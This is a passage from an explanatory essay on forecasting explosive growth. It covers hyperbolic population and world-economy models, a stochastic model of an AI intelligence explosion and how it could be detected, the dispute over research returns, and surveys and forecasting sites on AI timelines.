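Rocha also thinks von Foerster's larger point was that past data can't predict a system that adapts and regulates itself. That point is harder to find in the paper. Von Foerster and his colleagues said the close fit justified "considerable confidence" that technology would keep feeding a growing population for at least three more generations. They defended their mathematics when critics attacked the paper in letters to *Science*, and in 1962 they published a reply, "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". A projection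 shows what follows if a trend continues, while a forecast also requires a judgment about whether it will. This defence works for the paper as a projection. But a projection's margin of error covers much less than readers may think, and von Foerster and his colleagues encouraged this misunderstanding when they wrote that they could "predict doomsday within approximately 10 years".

### Roodman's model of the world economy

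Growth in economic output has slowed less than population growth. Roodman, writing for Open Philanthropy, studied gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In 1990 dollars, it grew from about $1.6 billion (4 million people living on $400 a year each) to about $74 trillion. Roodman chose output because it seems a better guide than population to how much a society can innovate. A curve of von Foerster's kind fits these figures very well and reaches infinity in 2047.

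A smooth curve leaves out plagues, wars and lucky inventions, so Roodman built a model that includes chance. The economy's expected growth depends on its size, as in the hyperbolic equation, but random shocks constantly push output up or down. Shocks have lasting effects because a smaller economy grows more slowly. The model uses stochastic calculus, which economists also use to price stock options.

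Roodman fitted the model to the historical figures and then simulated alternative histories, each starting in 10,000 BCE. In a set of twenty, one economy exploded by 3000 BCE, while others still had not by 5000 CE. When he started from the known output of 2019, the median year of explosion was 2047, and the 95% confidence range for that median was 16 years either side.

Roodman had hoped that adding chance would make an infinite economy possible but not inevitable. Instead, the fitted model, run forward from 2019, gives only a 1 in 10^69 chance that the explosion never happens. Nobody could reasonably be that sure of anything about the world economy. The number makes sense only if the equation is right, and von Foerster's margin of error depended on the same assumption. Roodman's simulations include the randomness of history and the imprecision of the fit but, as he acknowledges in a footnote,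 not uncertainty about the structure of the model.

Unlike von Foerster and colleagues, Roodman tested the model on data it had not been fitted to. For each of 14 dates, Roodman fitted the model only to earlier figures, simulated many paths up to that date and checked where the real output fell among them. If the model were right, the real outputs should be spread evenly across the simulated percentiles, with about one in ten above the 90th.

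| Period | Actual output compared with the simulations |
|---|---|
| 1820 | At the 95th percentile |
| 1870 and 1913 | Above the 90th percentile, even with the earlier acceleration included in the fit |
| Since 1990 | Four low results in a row |

Three such high results in a row suggest that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. The low results since 1990 show that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the earlier pattern implies. Population growth likewise fell below the curve before total population did, but Roodman thinks it is hard to tell a permanent slowdown from a pause lasting a century or so. Some earlier slowdowns ended in a burst of innovation.

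Economic theory and the data both give the curve some support. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If labour, capital and skills all double, output doubles. If technology doubles too, the other three become twice as productive, and output quadruples. With four times as much to reinvest, the economy can then triple all four, which multiplies output by nine. The growth rate keeps rising because richer societies can invest more in finding new ideas. Many standard models avoid this result by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever the size of the economy. Roodman finds that assumption implausible, since societies spend more on research as they become richer.

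Roodman still doubted that the model could be trusted near 2047. Technology may have limits, and aviation advanced far less in the fifty years after the first Moon landing than in the fifty before it. New inventions also take time to spread, so output can become enormous without becoming infinite, as in Ord's argument about rounds of improvement. People change their behaviour too, as they did with family size. When Roodman added natural resources to a version of the model without random shocks, the simulated economy took off, used up its resources and collapsed.

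Roodman concludes that the world economy is unstable and that its future could include a boom, a collapse or some mixture of the two. Roodman thinks AI is the most plausible cause of the next explosion if the long-term pattern continues. But like Ord, Roodman takes the model's prediction of infinity as a sign that the model fails at some point before then, and the model can't show when.

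## A random model of an intelligence explosion

Roodman added random shocks to a model of the world economy. In October 2026, Li and colleagues did something similar for AI that improves AI. Their model replaces the single date of a hyperbolic equation with a probability for every date. It is simple enough to solve exactly, so we can trace where the spread of dates comes from.

### The feedback law

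The model starts from the equation Chan and colleagues use for software progress:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour speeds up research. If λ is 1, doubling research labour doubles the rate of progress. β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

Chan and colleagues' assumption that an automated workforce grows in proportion to software quality means that E = kA, where k is a constant. This follows directly if better software means cheaper software, since a company can then run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If better software means smarter AI instead, the proportionality is a guess, and they call it potentially questionable. Replacing E with kA gives

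dA/dt = c · A^(1+λ−β), where c = k^λ

This is the hyperbolic equation again, with the exponent e equal to λ − β. A reaches infinity only if λ is larger than β, meaning their ratio r = λ/β is above 1. Chan and colleagues average the estimates for the three subfields and get 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so r is about 1.39 and e is the 0.39 given earlier.

The date also depends on the starting speed. Li and colleagues use a growth rate of 0.154 a month, which would double software efficiency every 4.5 months if it stayed constant. In the equation, however, growth accelerates from the first day, so the first doubling takes only 3.94 months and efficiency reaches infinity after 1/(0.39 × 0.154), or 16.65 months. The 19 months given earlier for the same equation comes from treating 4.5 months as the actual length of the first doubling. The two readings of "doubles every 4.5 months" therefore give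 dates more than two months apart. Both periods begin when AI takes over all AI research, which has not happened yet.

### Improvements that arrive at random

In the random model, software quality, A, rises in separate steps called ideas. Each idea multiplies A by 1 + h, so h is 1 if an idea doubles A and 0.1 if it adds 10%. The wait for the next idea is random, and the idea is no more likely to arrive today after a long wait than after a short one. The average arrival rate is proportional to A^e, so better software brings ideas sooner. Li and colleagues call this a Good process, after I. J. Good.

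Every idea shortens the expected wait for the next one by the same factor:

q = 1/(1 + h)^e

If the expected wait for the first idea is w, the expected waits are w, wq, wq² and so on. Adding up the infinite series gives the mean explosion time:

mean = w/(1 − q)

A random wait of this kind has a standard deviation equal to its own mean, so its variance is the mean squared. The waits are independent, which means that their variances w², w²q², w²q⁴ and so on also add up:

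standard deviation = w/√(1 − q²)

For ideas that double capability, w is 4.5 months and q is 2^(−0.39), or 0.763. The mean is 4.5/0.237, about 19 months, and the standard deviation is 4.5/0.646, about 7 months. Ideas that add only 10% have to arrive more often to produce the same initial growth, so w is 0.62 months and q is 0.964. This gives a mean of about 17 months and a standard deviation of 2.3 months.

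| Effect of each idea | Mean explosion time (months) | Standard deviation (months) | 5% to 95% range (months) | Chance of explosion within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 1% | 16.7 | 0.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | almost zero |
| Adds 10% | 17.0 | 2.3 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 0.7% |
| Doubles capability | 19.0 | 7.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 14% |
| Multiplies capability by ten | 25.2 | 16.4 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 20% |

As ideas get smaller, their randomness averages out and the distribution of explosion times converges on the smooth equation's 16.65 months. Larger ideas make an early explosion more likely, even though they push the mean later. The distribution is right-skewed because one long wait at the start is enough to make the explosion late, while a very early explosion needs several short waits in a row. When each idea is a doubling, the wait for the first one accounts for 42% of the variance.

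Real improvements differ in size, which widens the spread. Li and colleagues prove that, for a given mean and a given initial arrival rate, equal-sized ideas produce the smallest relative spread. In one variant with unequal sizes, a process with a mean of 19 months has a standard deviation of about 9 months instead of 7.

Li and colleagues say that these numbers illustrate their theorems and are not forecasts of AI development, partly because h has no direct counterpart in the data. Whether the explosion date is predictable to within weeks or to within years depends on how lumpy AI research is, which nobody has measured. Randomness doesn't affect whether the explosion happens in this model, where it is certain if r is above 1 and impossible otherwise. Like Roodman's 1 in 10^69, that certainty depends on the equation being right.

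### Relative uncertainty near the explosion

One might expect the date to become clearer as the explosion approaches. In calendar time it does, but not in proportion to the time left. After three doublings, the remaining expected waits are wq³, wq⁴, wq⁵ and so on, which is the original series multiplied by q³. The mean and the standard deviation have shrunk by the same factor, so their ratio is still

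standard deviation/mean = √((1 − q)/(1 + q))

The standard deviation of the time left is 37% of the mean if each idea doubles capability and 14% if each adds 10%, however far the process has gone. With doublings, the 95% date is about 3.3 times as far away as the 5% date throughout the process. For example, when the next doubling is expected to take one month, the mean time left is 4.2 months, and the 5% to 95% range is 2.1 to 7.1 months.

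The result assumes the forecaster already knows e, h and the current arrival rate. A forecaster who starts out unsure of them could learn from the ideas that arrive, which could shrink their relative uncertainty for a while.

Li and colleagues suggest tying plans for safeguards to the current doubling time instead of a calendar date. Suppose a safeguard takes twelve months to set up and must be ready before the explosion with 95% probability. With doubling-sized ideas, work must start while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. In their calibration, the doubling time has already fallen to 4.5 months on the day AI takes over the research, so a government that waited until then would start too late to meet the 95% target.

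### Why the mean wait is infinite

So far the exponent e has been exactly 0.39. If e is uncertain and might be barely above zero, the mean explosion time becomes infinite, even if e is definitely positive and the explosion is therefore certain.

The smooth formula 1/(e × 0.154) shows why. The wait is 16.65 months when e is 0.39, 14 years when e is 0.039, and 139 years when e is 0.0039. If all small values of e are about equally likely, then e is ten times less likely to lie between 0.0039 and 0.039 than between 0.039 and 0.39. But the waits in the lower band are ten times longer, so both bands add the same amount to the mean. Each band below them adds that amount again, and there are infinitely many such bands above zero, so the mean is infinite.

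Li and colleagues derive the size of this tail. For large t,

chance that the wait exceeds t ≈ p/(g · P · t)

where p is the probability density of e at zero, P is the probability that e is positive and g is the initial growth rate. Doubling t only halves the chance, which is too slow a decline for the mean to be finite.

The median wait, unlike the mean, is finite. Li and colleagues give r a distribution whose 90% interval matches a published one, from 0.73 to 2.09. This gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. In those cases, the smooth equation's median wait is 17.3 months, with a 15% chance of more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. Including the other 26%, in which the explosion never comes, raises the median to about 27 months. The mean is infinite even without that 26%, so any average date a forecaster reports depends on where the calculation cut off the tail.

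### Telling acceleration from steady growth

Chan and colleagues want governments to be able to detect the start of an intelligence explosion, and propose that companies report standard measures of AI research. Li and colleagues ask how soon detection is possible under very favourable conditions. Their observer knows the starting rate of ideas and sees exactly when each idea arrives. The observer also knows that either ideas keep arriving at the starting rate, which means steady exponential growth, or the rate rises by a known percentage with each idea. After n ideas the observer has to choose between these two possibilities, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm and at most a 5% chance of missing a real acceleration.

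Random waits vary so much that a few short ones prove little. Write ℓ for the amount by which each idea raises the logarithm of the arrival rate, so that ℓ = e · ln(1 + h). After k ideas, the two possibilities differ by kℓ on this scale, and the evidence from the next wait is roughly proportional to (kℓ)². Adding up these squares over n ideas gives about ℓ²n³/3. The number of ideas needed comes from

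ℓ²n³ = 12z²

where z is 1.645 for an error of 5%. Solving for n gives 3.19/ℓ^(2/3).

For doublings, ℓ is 0.270 and n is 7.6. For 10% ideas, ℓ is 0.037 and n is 28.6. The expected time left after n ideas is q^n times the original mean, or 12.7% of it for doublings and 34.5% for 10% ideas. So by the time the observer can decide, roughly 87% of the expected wait has passed for doublings and 65% for 10% ideas.

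The formula is exact only in the limit of very small ideas. Li and colleagues also computed the smallest whole number of ideas that meets the 5% standard, and it makes detection slightly later:

| | Each idea doubles capability | Each idea adds 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas needed, by the formula | 7.6 | 28.6 |
| Share of expected wait passed, by the formula | 87.3% | 65.5% |
| Ideas needed, exactly | 9 | 30 |
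| Share of expected wait passed, exactly | 91.2% | 67.2% |
| Expected time of the decision | 17.3 months | 11.4 months |
| Expected time left | 1.7 months | 5.6 months |

With doublings, the ninth idea is also when progress becomes more than ten times faster. An observer who relied on this test alone would confirm the acceleration only after most of it had happened. Ideas that add 1% each give more warning. The test then needs 130 ideas to reach a decision, but it does so after 6.6 months on average, with about ten months left.

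A real observer would do worse. If the starting rate is unknown, Li and colleagues expect the test to need about 1.6 times as many ideas, though they have not proved it. If the acceleration might be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of ideas is enough. Ideas are also hard to count. OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. Measures of activity, such as the 3.1 workdays of AI agents' running time that OpenAI recorded for each human workday by mid-August, can't replace a count of ideas because an observer can't infer r from them. But a real observer could look at evidence that the model leaves out, including the contents of the ideas.

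Li and colleagues' observer is sure that any acceleration follows a power law. Ord argues that without such an assumption, no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out a singularity, because stronger growth later can offset growth that looks too weak now. He still counts returns above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and returns below 1 as some evidence against one.

### The dispute over r

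The values 1.40 and 1.01 come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). Ho and Whitfill put little trust in these estimates. They measured research effort by counting published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and compared its growth with the growth in software efficiency. Counting papers by field misses ideas that cross between fields. Language models, for example, depend on a technique inspired by work in computer vision. For software efficiency, they had only an average growth rate, not yearly figures.

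They also call some of the estimates unrealistic, because a λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. Economists usually assume that it less than doubles progress, because researchers duplicate one another's work. Ho and Whitfill hope that the ratio r is more reliable than λ and β separately, but the explosion date also depends on the difference between λ and β. If r stays at 1.39 and λ is lowered to 1, e falls to 0.28 and the smooth date moves from 16.65 months to about 23 months.

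Ho and Whitfill tried a second method with figures from OpenAI. On a logarithmic scale, its computing power grew at about 1.3 a year between 2022 and 2025 and its staff at 0.85, while software efficiency across the field grew at 1.1. They give computing power a weight of about two-thirds, based on its share of research spending. If labour has the remaining third, research inputs grew at 1.15 a year, and r is about 0.96 (1.1/1.15). This is just below the threshold, but the uncertainty is easily large enough that the true value could be above it.

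Both estimates describe years in which companies added researchers and chips at the same time. In a software explosion, only the number of researchers would grow quickly. Ho and Whitfill calculate that, with a weight of one-third on labour, every estimate of r should fall to a third of its value. The published central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 would become 0.4 to 0.6, and there would be no explosion.

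Whether that correction is right depends on how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) studied this using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and its two models gave opposite answers. According to Ho and Whitfill, labour can replace computing power in the simpler model. In the other, which assumes that experiments must keep pace with the size of the largest AI systems, labour and computing power are each of little use without the other. Chan and colleagues note that researchers don't know whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest systems.

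*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a standard economic formula in which labour and computing power can replace each other only to a limited extent. With one plausible setting, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of at most about 30, which would still allow a year's progress in twelve days. If labour and computing power have equal weight in the formula, a tenfold speed-up takes about 800 times today's research labour. That might be within reach, since Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least two million top researchers, and such companies now employ thousands of people.

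Davidson, Halperin and colleagues are more confident in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026) that an explosion can overcome these obstacles. Their model covers research in several sectors, so software can benefit from advances elsewhere, and a richer economy pays for more research. These feedback loops help to offset diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation of other research produce a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent it as long as automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. The argument depends heavily on that condition, and Chan and colleagues point out that there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

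### Delays and diverted labour

A new idea speeds up research only after a company has built it into the AI systems that do the research, and the largest training runs can take three months or more. Li and colleagues therefore study a version of the smooth equation in which today's research labour depends on the software of some fixed time ago. Any such delay, however short, removes the singularity. During each period as long as the delay, research labour depends only on software that existed before the period began, so progress in that period is finite. As in Ord's argument about rounds of improvement, infinite progress would then take infinitely many periods, and so infinite time. A random version of the model with a fixed delay doesn't explode either.

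Growth can be extreme even without a singularity. With a three-month delay and r at 1.39, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, software a thousand times better than at the start would be a million times better about six months later, and a trillion times better six months after that. Knowing that A never becomes infinite therefore helps little in forecasting when AI will pass a fixed level.

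Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that these delays might not stay fixed, because better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past and AI could keep shortening them. Ord shows that a singularity would require the rounds to shrink fast enough for their total time to be finite. Halving each time, as in Solomonoff's toy model, is fast enough, but if the rounds take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the total time has no limit and there is no singularity. Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds can approach zero length. He expects growth to accelerate while they are getting shorter, continue as a fast exponential once they reach a minimum, and finally level off.

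Companies could also slow the process by giving AI researchers other work, such as safety. In Li and colleagues' smooth model, diverting a constant half of the labour from the start delays the explosion from 16.65 months to about 44 but doesn't prevent it. To turn the singularity into exponential growth, the diverted share has to rise with capability, to 47% when the software is ten times better than at the start and 85% when it is a thousand times better. Even then, oversight may not keep up. In one of their examples, nearly all the labour eventually goes to oversight and capability still outgrows it, because ideas for oversight get harder to find faster than ideas for capability do.

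## Surveys of AI researchers since 2016

Li and colleagues derive all their dates from one equation, so a mistake in it would make them all unreliable. Experts answering a survey can each reason however they like, and their combined answers reflect doubts that no single model includes. But nobody can check their reasoning, and small changes in a question's wording can move the answer by decades.

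AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. The dates 2047 and 2116 that Sarma and colleagues cite come from its 2023 survey.

### From three answers to a curve

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues explain the method in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). Half of the respondents, chosen at random, give the chance that AI will be able to do something within 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half give the number of years until that chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. (For machines that outperform people at every task, the longest period is 40 years instead of 50, because of a mistake in an earlier survey that AI Impacts kept for consistency.)

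Either way, each person supplies three points. Grace and colleagues fit a curve to each person's points to get a probability for every year. The curve is a gamma distribution, which is right-skewed and has two adjustable numbers. They then average everyone's probabilities for each year, and the headline date is the year when the average reaches 50%.

The table shows what averaging does to three invented respondents.

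| By the end of | Person A | Person B | Person C | Average | Middle answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50% | 5% | 0% | 18% | 5% |
| 2040 | 90% | 20% | 0% | 37% | 20% |
| 2060 | 100% | 50% | 5% | 52% | 50% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% | 20% | 67% | 80% |

The average and median forecasts both reach 50% at about 2060, but the average gives more probability to both early and very late dates. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found this pattern for every milestone he compared in the 2023 data. The average combines each researcher's uncertainty with the disagreement between researchers. Adamczewski uses the median, but with very low confidence that it is an improvement.

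Averaging the years instead of the probabilities would be useless. The mean answer for when full automation of labour becomes 50% likely was about 784,000 years. Grace and colleagues recorded "never" as 100 million years, so fewer than one "never" in a hundred answers is enough to produce a mean that large.

The curves sometimes fit poorly, since a curve with two adjustable numbers can't pass through every set of three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski found extremely poor fits in more than 15% of cases. But when he used curves that matched every answer exactly, the combined forecast hardly changed.

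### Four surveys in eight years

The 2016 survey had 352 respondents. The summer 2022 survey had 738, who had published at either of two major conferences, and the October 2023 survey had 2,778 from six conferences and journals. AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The group's website reports 1,580 respondents and sums up their views in the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

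AI Impacts received responses from about 17% of the people it contacted in 2022 and 15% in 2023. The 2023 invitations offered $50 and described the subject vaguely, so that people with strong opinions about AI would not be more likely to respond. Grace and colleagues looked for signs of bias and found none large enough to matter much. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI will become smarter than people. Enthusiasts are therefore less likely to have dominated the survey, but few of the forecasts rest on extensive thought.

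The two main questions are when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" and when the same will be true of every occupation. The table shows when the combined forecast reached a 50% probability.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation (full automation of labour) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for machines that outperform people at every task moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and then by 13 years in little more than a year. The date for automating every occupation moved 28 years later and then 48 years earlier. OpenAI launched ChatGPT between the last two surveys. The 2023 survey covered more conferences, but this doesn't explain the change, because respondents from the original two had very similar opinions to the rest. The date with a 10% chance of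 machines that are better at every task moved much less, from 2029 to 2027.

Grace and colleagues also made a forecast without asking for a date. They asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level ability their area of AI had covered since they started working in it. At the same pace, the median area would reach human-level ability in 19 years. This is a straight-line forecast of the kind Kurzweil criticises, and the respondents' experience suggests it is too slow. In 2023, 60% said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, and only 17% said the first half.

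### A gap of 69 years

The 2023 respondents predicted that full automation of occupations would come 69 years after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The gap was also more than 60 years in the two earlier surveys. But occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation too, and full automation should not come later.

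The instructions for both questions included "Think feasibility, not adoption," so Sarma and colleagues can't be right that the date for full automation is later because it requires economic deployment as well as capability. Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason, but they point out two differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after respondents had named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Respondents who had just thought of a hard case probably gave later dates.

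The 69-year gap shrinks to ten years at the early end, where the forecasts reach a 10% chance in 2027 and 2037. It widens later because the curve for occupations rises very slowly. Adamczewski's reconstruction of that curve reaches 20% in 2051 and 80% only in 2843. On such a flat curve, a difference of a few percentage points can move the median by a decade.

That flat curve doesn't describe a typical respondent either. Adamczewski plotted the probability of full automation by 2080 and by 2100 on each respondent's curve, and found one large group near zero and another near 100%. An average of about 50% therefore mostly reflects how many people are in each group.

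Asking for a probability instead of a date also changes the answer. The table gives the median answers from 2023, before any curve-fitting.

| Question | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

Respondents asked when there would be an even chance that machines were better than people at every task typically said in 20 years, while those asked for probabilities typically didn't reach 50% until 40 years. In the combined curves, the medians are 17 and 34 years, respectively. Sarma and colleagues estimate that wording shifts forecasts by ten to fifteen years for the same definition of AI, slightly less than the difference here.

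Nobody has shown why this happens. The numbers in the question may act as hints, so a list of years running up to 40 or 50 makes timelines that long seem normal. The direction of the effect also matches the experiments on exponential growth, in which people judged dates better than quantities. But a probability isn't a quantity that grows exponentially, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

Grace and colleagues treat the effect of wording as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts. AI Impacts defends its questions about human extinction by arguing that wording made little difference to the answers. According to its *FAQ* on methods, four versions got similar answers in 2023, with a median of 5% for three and 10% for the other. But the 10% median is double the others, the same ratio as between 34 years and 17 years.

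Readers usually see only one of the dates. Adamczewski checked 20 publications that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported either main forecast. Six gave only the date for tasks (2047), and one also gave the date for occupations (2116). When *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gave a preliminary date of 2059 without the answers about occupations, AI Impacts itself called this kind of selection biased. Adamczewski gets a third date from the 2023 survey, a median of 2073, by weighting both questions equally and using the middle answer.

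### The speed of takeoff

A forecast of when human-level AI will arrive does not cover how quickly it will improve afterwards. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked about this separately in a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013. They defined human-level AI as AI that can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical person, an easier standard than Grace's. The median respondent gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2040.

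Respondents then had to assume that such AI existed and give the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years, and within thirty. These are the median answers:

| Group | Responses | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 15% | 90% |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 10% | 60% |
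| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 5% | 50% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 5% | 55% |
| All | 170 | 10% | 75% |

The overall figure of 75% depends heavily on the first group, which supplied more than 40% of the responses and consists of people committed to building general AI. The most-cited authors put the probability of superhuman AI within thirty years at no more than 50%.

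Müller and Bostrom conclude that experts give a low probability to "a fast takeoff", but Bostrom defines a fast takeoff in *Superintelligence* as one that lasts days at most. Their survey question doesn't distinguish a takeoff that lasts a weekend from one that lasts 23 months, although a government could do far more during the longer one.

Grace's surveys included a similar question. The median answer in 2016, 2022 and 2023 was a 10% chance within two years of human-level AI, while the median for thirty years rose from 50% in 2016 to 60% in the later surveys. Between 2022 and 2023, respondents moved their forecast for human-level AI 13 years earlier, but their typical view of what would follow it did not change.

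Grace and colleagues also asked about the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI does nearly all research and makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. That seems high beside the 10%, but respondents may accept that research would speed up and still expect vastly superhuman AI to take longer than two years. Nobody can score these answers until human-level AI exists.

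### The Millennium Prize forecast

The surveys also cover narrower tasks, and AI has already done one of the hardest. AI Impacts asked when AI would be able to solve a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the median answer in the December 2024 survey was about 2054. AI Impacts published that median in September 2026. The same month, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by AI, that solves the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. The proof came about 28 years earlier than the median forecast.

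The error is slightly larger by the surveys' definition. Grace and colleagues count a task as feasible once a leading company could get AI to do it with less than a year's work, so this one may have become feasible in late 2025.

The questionnaire didn't require respondents to give a probability for a date as early as September 2026, 21 months after the survey. Respondents who were asked about fixed years gave their first probability for ten years ahead, and the others gave a year for a 10% chance. Any figure for September 2026 therefore comes mostly from the shape of the curve fitted to their answers.

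Respondents as a group probably gave what happened a chance of roughly a few percent. A respondent with a median of 30 years who thinks the chance is the same every year gives about 4% to the first 21 months. If the yearly chance starts at zero and builds up, the figure can be below 1%. The average over all respondents is probably higher than the typical respondent's figure, because it includes a minority who expect early success. In the 2023 forecast for AI doing every task, the average reached 10% within about four years, although its median was 24 years away. Stretching that curve to a median of 30 years would put the 10% date at about 2029.

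Other forecasters did little better. Todd, who writes about AI timelines and expected faster progress than most, gave the breakthrough a 7% chance by December 2027. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports an expert panel's forecasts of whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. The most optimistic quarter gave 81% and the least optimistic quarter 30%. Even 81% by 2040 is only about 10% a year if the chance is constant. Todd writes that few people predicted the breakthrough but that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did so in July 2025.

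Todd attributes his mistake to expecting a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. He misjudged both the threshold and the speed of progress. Survey respondents may have made the same mistake. In 2023 they expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a famous problem.

The respondents probably gave too little probability to early dates in general. One early success wouldn't be enough to show this. An event with a 4% chance should happen one time in 25, and the 2023 survey covered 39 tasks, so a surprise or two was likely. But AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October 2026, Todd reports, and most short-range forecasts also underestimated AI progress in 2025 and 2026.

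### What the median leaves out

Someone who read only "2054" had no reason to prepare for AI solving such a problem in 2026. A full distribution would still have been a poor forecast, but it would have shown that the experts gave this a small chance, large enough to matter to anyone who needed years to prepare.

Respondents also disagree widely. In 2023, among those who named dates, about one in seven gave an even chance that machines would be better than people at every task within seven years, while about as many thought it would take 50 years or more to reach an even chance. Adamczewski's combined forecast gives a 20% chance that machines can do all tasks or occupations by 2048, but a quarter of the respondents put that chance below 1%, and a quarter put it above 60%. Ord uses this kind of disagreement to argue for planning with broad timelines.

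The charts in earlier papers made this spread easy to miss. They showed a narrow 95% confidence band around the average curve. That band measures how precisely the survey estimated the average opinion. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart. Von Foerster's margin of error was easy to misread in a similar way.

Adamczewski recommends replacing the median with two dates and saying that full automation is unlikely (20%) by 2048 but probable (80%) by 2103. This is better than a single year, but it leaves out the early tail. Respondents had probably given the Navier–Stokes solution a chance of a few percent, and an event that unlikely would fall outside any range that starts at 20%.

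Forecasts also depend on who is asked. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that 91% of staff at the AI company Anthropic expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. These figures are shares of people, not probabilities, so each person who agreed may be only fairly confident. Anthropic's staff see new systems early, but people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join an AI company. AI experts don't always give the earliest dates, however. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported median forecasts for AI that reliably completes eight-hour software tasks of 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

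### Metaculus

Members of the public can revise their forecasts on the website Metaculus at any time, so changes of opinion show up there sooner than in occasional surveys. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus estimates for artificial general intelligence went from about 50 years away to about five as of 2025, even for definitions that require robotic skills. The passage of time accounts for only a small part of this change. They describe forecasts in general as having moved over the past five years, and if the 50-year figure also dates from about 2020, the expected date moved from about 2070 to about 2030. Grace and colleagues report that the median Metaculus forecast was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025.

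These dates aren't directly comparable with the survey's 2047, because Metaculus settles its questions by specific tests, which AI could pass while people still did many jobs better or more cheaply. The direction of change is easier to compare. Sarma and colleagues find that surveys, forecasting sites and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and they think this agreement between independent methods strengthens the signal. But the methods aren't fully independent, since survey respondents and Metaculus users follow the same news and can read one another's forecasts.

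A forecaster who uses evidence well should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. If more evidence of rapid AI progress is likely, the forecast should already allow for it. A move of 40 years in one direction therefore suggests that the earlier Metaculus forecasts gave too little probability to rapid progress. It doesn't show that the five-year forecast is right, because forecasters who have underestimated progress several times may overcorrect.

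## Forecasts of AI progress in 2025 and 2026 scored against results

Most of the survey forecasts concern dates decades away, so nobody can say yet whether forecasters are now overcorrecting. Forecasts for the next year or two are easier to check. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began collecting them every month from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In October 2026 Todd, who had joined the panel in August 2025, compared its forecasts and his own with the results. He concluded that almost everyone had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did.

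### Scoring a spread of dates

Suppose a forecaster gives an AI milestone a 10% chance of arriving in 2027, 30% in 2028, 25% in 2029, 20% in 2030 and 15% later or never. The Brier score, a common scoring rule, takes the difference between each probability and the outcome, which is 1 for the period in which the milestone arrives and 0 for the others, then squares the differences and adds them up. Lower scores are better. If the milestone arrives in 2029, the score is 0.1² + 0.3² + 0.75² + 0.2² + 0.15², or 0.725.

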